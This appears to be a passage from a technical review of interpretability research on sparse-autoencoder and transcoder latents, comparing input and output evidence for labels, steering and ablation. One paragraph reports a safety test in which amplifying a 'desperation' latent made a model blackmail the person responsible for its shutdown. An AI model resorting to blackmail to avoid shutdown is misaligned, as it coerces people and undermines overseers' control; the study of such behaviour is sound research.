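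For typical latents, Bricken and colleagues relied on broader but weaker tests. One researcher, who didn't know which units were neurons and which were latents, rated how well an interpretation fitted each unit's activations and its effects on the output. Across 162 units, the median score out of 14 was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A language model also used written descriptions to predict which tokens each unit promoted. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons (guessing would give 50%). The researcher formed each interpretation from the same evidence used to score it, so a high rating means the evidence was consistent but doesn't show that the interpretation survived an attempt to refute it.

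## When input evidence and downstream evidence disagree

The Arabic latent responds to Arabic script and also promotes it, so one label covers both what activates it and what it does. Many units can't be labelled this way. In a preliminary note that Anthropic published in May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two latents that look the same by the usual evidence but have different effects. They asked a language model for the colour of grass in one word, and it answered "Green". The two latents, from a cross-layer transcoder, were active on the same token of the question, in similar middle layers. Both responded most strongly to computer code about the colour green, and the words they promoted were all related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged.

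### Two latents for green

The researchers then looked at which later latents each one connects to. The latent that made no difference connects to latents for hexadecimal colour codes, such as 00FF00 for green, which programmers use to set colours on web pages. Some of these latents predict the next digits of a code, and others recognise the syntax around it. The latent that changed the answer connects to latents for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model write "green".

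This suggested asking a question whose answer should depend on the hexadecimal latent. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the latent, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The latent does affect the model's answers, but the question about grass could not show this effect.

The note ranks the connections by TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution), which adjusts the virtual weight between two latents for how often they are active together. A simplified version multiplies the virtual weight by the average product of the two activations. Suppose a latent for green has a virtual weight of 4 to a latent for envelopes and 1 to a latent for hexadecimal digits. If the average products are 0 and 2, the adjusted weights are 0 and 2, so the digits latent ranks first. The adjustment matters because many virtual weights in Claude 3.5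 Haiku connect latents that were never active together over millions of tokens, as Turner and colleagues note.

### Ranking latents that look alike

To test whether these connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five latents. The latents in each group had similar examples and promoted similar words, but suppressing only one of them changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that one. If it put the right latent in position r out of n, the score was

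normalised rank = (r − 1) / (n − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5. The researchers varied the order of the candidates so that the right latent appeared twice in each position.

| Evidence given to the model | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and downstream latents | 0.381 |
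| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, a score of 0.457 corresponds to an average position of 2.4 and a score of 0.355 to 2.1, while guessing gives 2.5. Downstream latents therefore helped more than promoted words did, but even with all the evidence the model often put the wrong latent first. Ten groups are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Because the researchers chose latents with similar examples and promoted words, those two kinds of evidence were bound to do badly. The test shows that downstream connections can distinguish such latents, but it doesn't measure how often researchers need to do so.

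A latent's connections sometimes also correct how researchers read its examples. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three latents seemed to concern blue. One of them connects to latents for the red, green and blue channels of a screen. From these connections, the researchers saw that its examples were about the three colours as a group. Another seemed to be a general colour latent. Only suppressing the third changed the answer from "blue" to "red".

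The note applies the same approach to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could use evidence of an affair to blackmail the person responsible for the shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Of several latents related to desperation, one connects to latents about acting on it, while the others connect to latents about discussing it. Amplifying the first latent made the model blackmail the person, and amplifying the others had no effect. The connections matched the results here, but explanations based on them depend on the later latents being labelled correctly.

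### Input features and output features

Two papers from 2025 had already separated what activates a latent from what it promotes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines a latent as an input feature if it mainly captures a pattern in the text, and as an output feature if it mainly influences the words the model produces. The paper gives each latent a score for each role, starting from the 20 tokens it promotes most according to the logit lens.

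The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are also on that list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the most likely token from the list. If the token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of size V, then

P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P with the latent amplified − P without

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B promotes forms of the word "primary" and activates on that word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promotes forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was moderately amplified, the model continued a story with a girl whose hair was a mess.

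The "primary" latent still has a sensible effect. A model that has just read "primary" should predict "school", so the later layers seem to use the latent as a record of the current word. Its list of promoted words is a poor guide to what the model will write. The hair latent may also detect something despite its input score of 0. It could be active on words that tend to come before "hair", such as "her", which would not count because they are not on the list.

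Arad and colleagues scored 100 latents in each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in the middle layers. Latents in the middle layers may respond to something more abstract than a token and act through other latents. If so, examples and promoted words would be hardest to use there, which is also where the two green latents were found. A few latents scored high on both measures, but they often promoted a word that appears alongside the expected word instead of the expected word itself. For example, amplifying a latent for "contact" produced "lenses".

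The output score also helps choose latents for steering. Without selection, amplifying a latent produced an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from its list per short text. For latents with an output score of at least 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. This comparison is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same list.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It scores whether the generated text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions.

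| Average score on AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, AxBench's original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement when comparing their selected latents with AxBench's original result. Compared with their own run without selection, the score improved by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so discarding a latent also removes its concept from the selected average. The output score seems to identify latents that steer better, but the improvement is smaller than the reported two- to threefold.

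### Describing both ends of a latent

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual descriptions, based on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, with two kinds based on the unit's effect on the model's output. *VocabProj* uses the words that the unit promotes or suppresses according to the logit lens. *TokenChange* amplifies the unit on 32 random passages and uses the words whose logits change most. In each case, a language model turns the evidence into a short description.

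A description can be right about what activates a unit and wrong about how the unit affects the output, so the researchers tested the two separately. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers generated three sets of text, one with the unit amplified and two with other units amplified. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

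Across several thousand neurons and SAE latents from four models, descriptions based on examples usually did better on the input test and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30%. Descriptions that combined the evidence generally did best on both tests, and in Gemma-2-2B they improved on the best single method by 6 to 10%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy. The input test is also easy to pass. If a latent responds only to red, the label "colours" would still pass if one of the five sentences mentioned red.

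The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 SAE latents, using only descriptions that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version of the input description | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

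Input evidence and downstream evidence can differ and still make sense together. For example, one unit is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. Together these facts suggest "trade war" or "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with DAFI, the agent that writes and tests descriptions. Among latents with reliable input and output descriptions, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%, compared with 59% in the table above, although the two studies used different criteria. Liu and colleagues therefore add a third, functional description of how the inputs that activate a latent relate to its effects on the output. On AxBench, their method also chose better latents for steering than the output score did.

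Evidence from the output can reveal inputs that the examples lack. In some SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, up to 29% of latents never became active on the available text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for such apparently dead latents from the words they promote or suppress and from their output descriptions. The prompts activated 62% of the tested latents in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those in the MLPs. The activated latents had seemed dead because the text did not contain the right input in the right position. In most cases, a single word after the start-of-text marker was enough to activate them.

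### Choosing latents by their association with a behaviour

Researchers often start from a behaviour instead of a latent. They run many prompts, rank the latents by how closely their activations follow the behaviour, and then steer or ablate the top-ranked ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether such rankings predict the effects of intervening.

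In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had selected 39 latents associated with the right answer on questions of this kind. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the layer's activations only a quarter as much, so on this prompt that latent had been lowering the probability of the right answer. The researchers picked this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

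Attribution patching, which estimates effects from the gradient, predicted both results well. The association between a latent and an answer comes from differences between prompts, while the gradient estimates the effect of changing the latent on the same prompt.

Guo and colleagues prove that the association between an activation and the output cannot generally determine the effect of changing that activation. Suppose two activations h₁ and h₂ are equal on every available prompt, and the output is F = h₂. A line fitted to h₁ predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but changing h₁ alone has no effect. More prompts on which h₁ and h₂ are equal would not help, because F = h₁ fits them equally well. In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so the activations within a group could differ along at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering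 change lay outside those directions.

The paper also divides the error of a fitted line into three parts. The first comes from correlation with other activations, as between h₁ and h₂. The second comes from nonlinear responses. If a latent's activation is always 0 or 10 and the output switches from 0 to 1 somewhere between 4 and 6, the fitted slope is 0.1, but a small change in activation at 0 or 10 doesn't affect the output. The third arises in ablation, because the size of the change depends on the prompt. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the output depends on it, with a gradient of 1, only where it is active. Ablation lowers the output by 5 on average, but multiplying the average change in activation (−5) by the average gradient (0.5) gives only −2.5.

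The researchers measured these errors in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to test them. In the median case, the effect estimated from the gradient was 2.8 to 4.6% as large as the fitted slope implied. When single ablations had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35% for the fitted lines.

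The second range is below chance because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. In three of the four models, the fitted line predicted almost no effect for about a third of the selected latents, even though the gradient predicted one. The line used only the final token, and nearly all of these latents were active only on earlier tokens. Using averages over all positions mostly fixed this problem, but the lines still overestimated the effects.

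A gradient measures the effect of small changes, so the effects of larger changes are harder to predict from it. When the researchers steered latents by an amount based on their highest observed activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all of them. At five times that amount, its estimate of the effect was off by more than half for most latents. The gradient ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 3 for the original statistical ranking and 1 for the fitted slopes.

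*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing latents by statistical scores alone was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks, partly because feature splitting leaves useful latents outside the top of the ranking.

Association can still be useful for finding candidates, and Guo and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. But a large effect is not enough to determine what a latent represents. A latent could change the probability of "Turkish" because it represents Turkey, languages, or the grammar of the sentence.

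### Effects that change with the context

One description of a latent's effect is enough only if the effect stays much the same. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this by removing the same latent in up to 64 contexts and recording how every logit changed. If vᵢ is the direction of the change in context i, scaled to length 1, the agreement over n contexts is the average cosine between pairs:

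C = [1 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ vᵢ · vₖ, over all pairs with i ≠ k

The agreement, C, is 1 if removing the latent always changes the logits in the same direction. But C can be low even when the latent does the same job in every prompt. Suppose a latent helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text. Removing it lowers the logit of "apple" by 1 in one prompt and the logit of "car" by 1 in another. With only those two logits, the changes are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so C is 0. Their average, (−0.5, −0.5), matches neither change.

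Hoang and colleagues call such latents pointer-like, after pointers in computer programs, which refer to values stored elsewhere. They call a latent value-like if it is tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in. Other patterns can also produce a low C, so their method checks whether the effects point in opposite directions, form several clusters or span only a few dimensions.

The researchers studied three SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. To find pointer-like latents, they used tasks that involved copying random words, choosing labels, applying made-up rules and translating. They kept latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task. In one SAE, removing nine of these latents together lowered accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average.

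Their effects seldom had a simple structure. Of 239 selections across the tasks and SAEs, only three had effects along a single direction and three in a few dimensions. Another 74 were diffuse, and the other 159 fitted none of the categories. As value-like latents, the researchers used those that helped to change a city's country without changing its other attributes. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of the latents with enough data showed some low-dimensional structure, but only 25 out of 10,632 had effects along a single direction.

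Single directions were therefore rare in both groups, which makes it hard to summarise a latent by one list of promoted words. The difference between the groups is harder to interpret. A latent that is active on nearly every example, whatever the answer, is unlikely to promote one particular answer, so the selection rule itself favoured diffuse effects. In the value-like group, the search picked as many as 12,900 latents from one SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of these may have little to do with countries. The study also covers only one layer of one model.

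### Labels that use both kinds of evidence

Newer labelling methods show the language model both what activates a latent and how the latent affects the output. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) provides five activating texts for each transcoder latent and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. If the latent mainly affects the output, its label takes the form "say X". The language model then groups the labelled latents into sets that represent steps in the computation.

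The method was tested on 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In 97 cases, it found a group of latents for the intermediate step, which is Texas in this example. In two others, the relevant latents were present but the method had not grouped them. In intervention tests, suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activation raised it. Both input and downstream evidence therefore support the labels, since the groups had the expected meaning and the expected effect.

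Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with human ones on 15 other prompts. A language model had to find the one member of a group among ten labelled latents. When the automatic method used the 50 most influential latents, the model was right 81% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human groups. But this test favoured the automatic method, which had formed its groups from such labels. When the model had to recognise texts that activated a group, the scores were almost equal, at about 82%. On arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to show the known steps of the calculation.

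*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) also gives the labelling model each latent's layer. Its instructions follow the pattern that Arad and colleagues found: activating texts are usually enough for input features, promoted and suppressed words are more useful for output features, and abstract features in the middle layers need both. The labels "Say X" and "Don't Say X" distinguish claims about the output from claims about the input. The labelling model may also mark a latent as uninterpretable, so it doesn't have to force a label on evidence that has no pattern.

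In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that descriptions from Delphi, a tool for labelling latents automatically, failed 38% of the time, sometimes because it had misidentified an output feature. They built an agent that could run causal experiments and revise its descriptions, but even with this extra evidence it scored no better than Delphi. They suspected that the agent might not be good enough, or that the scores might have a ceiling. If a score checks only what activates a latent, it will not rise when a description also states the latent's effects correctly.

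*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates a description of a latent directly from its decoder direction, without using activating texts. Labelling this way takes fewer resources, but the decoder direction shows only what the latent writes, so a separate test is needed to check whether the description also fits the texts that activate the latent.

### Three explanations for a mismatch

When a latent's effects don't match its label, the label may be wrong, as with the latent that was labelled as web development but responded to the Dart programming language. The label may also be right, but the model may not use the latent on the prompts being tested. Or the latent may detect one thing and cause another, in which case it needs two descriptions.

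New inputs and new interventions can separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What activates the latent in new texts | What suppressing it does |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Texts that don't fit the label, or only some of those that do | Fits a corrected label |
| The model doesn't use the latent on these prompts | Texts that fit the label | Nothing on these prompts, but fits the label on others |
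| Detection and effect differ | Texts that fit the label | Has a regular effect that needs its own description |

For the hexadecimal latent, the first step would be to test the label "green". The question about grass contained no colour code, but it included an instruction to put the answer between markup tags, which resemble computer code. The latent might therefore respond only to green in code. A researcher could check this by comparing four kinds of text, with and without green and with and without code. The label is right about the input if the latent is active on green both in code and outside it, but too broad if the latent is active on green only in code.

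The next step is to suppress the hexadecimal latent on questions that ask for the name or the code of several colours. Existing results suggest that this will change the code for green but not the name. Suppressing the colour-naming latent on the same questions would show whether it is specific to names. If suppression has no effect, a further check is needed, because another latent may compensate. Suppressing both latents together would show whether the hexadecimal latent helps with names when the colour-naming latent is suppressed.

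On present evidence, the hexadecimal latent fits a combination of the second and third explanations. The model doesn't need it to name the colour of grass, and "green" describes what activates it much better than what it does. Across latents, wrong labels are common, but they probably don't account for most mismatches. The descriptions that differed in 59% and 70.7% of cases had already passed tests, with input descriptions tested on inputs and output descriptions on outputs. Those tests were imperfect, so some descriptions may still be too broad, but the error rate would have to be very high to account for the difference.

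No list of words covers the effects of a pointer-like latent, so its second description has to take a different form. For a latent that helps with copying, the description has to be a rule, such as "promotes the word that followed this pattern earlier". A researcher can test the rule by changing the word to be copied and suppressing the latent each time. If the rule is right, the logit that falls should always be the new word's.
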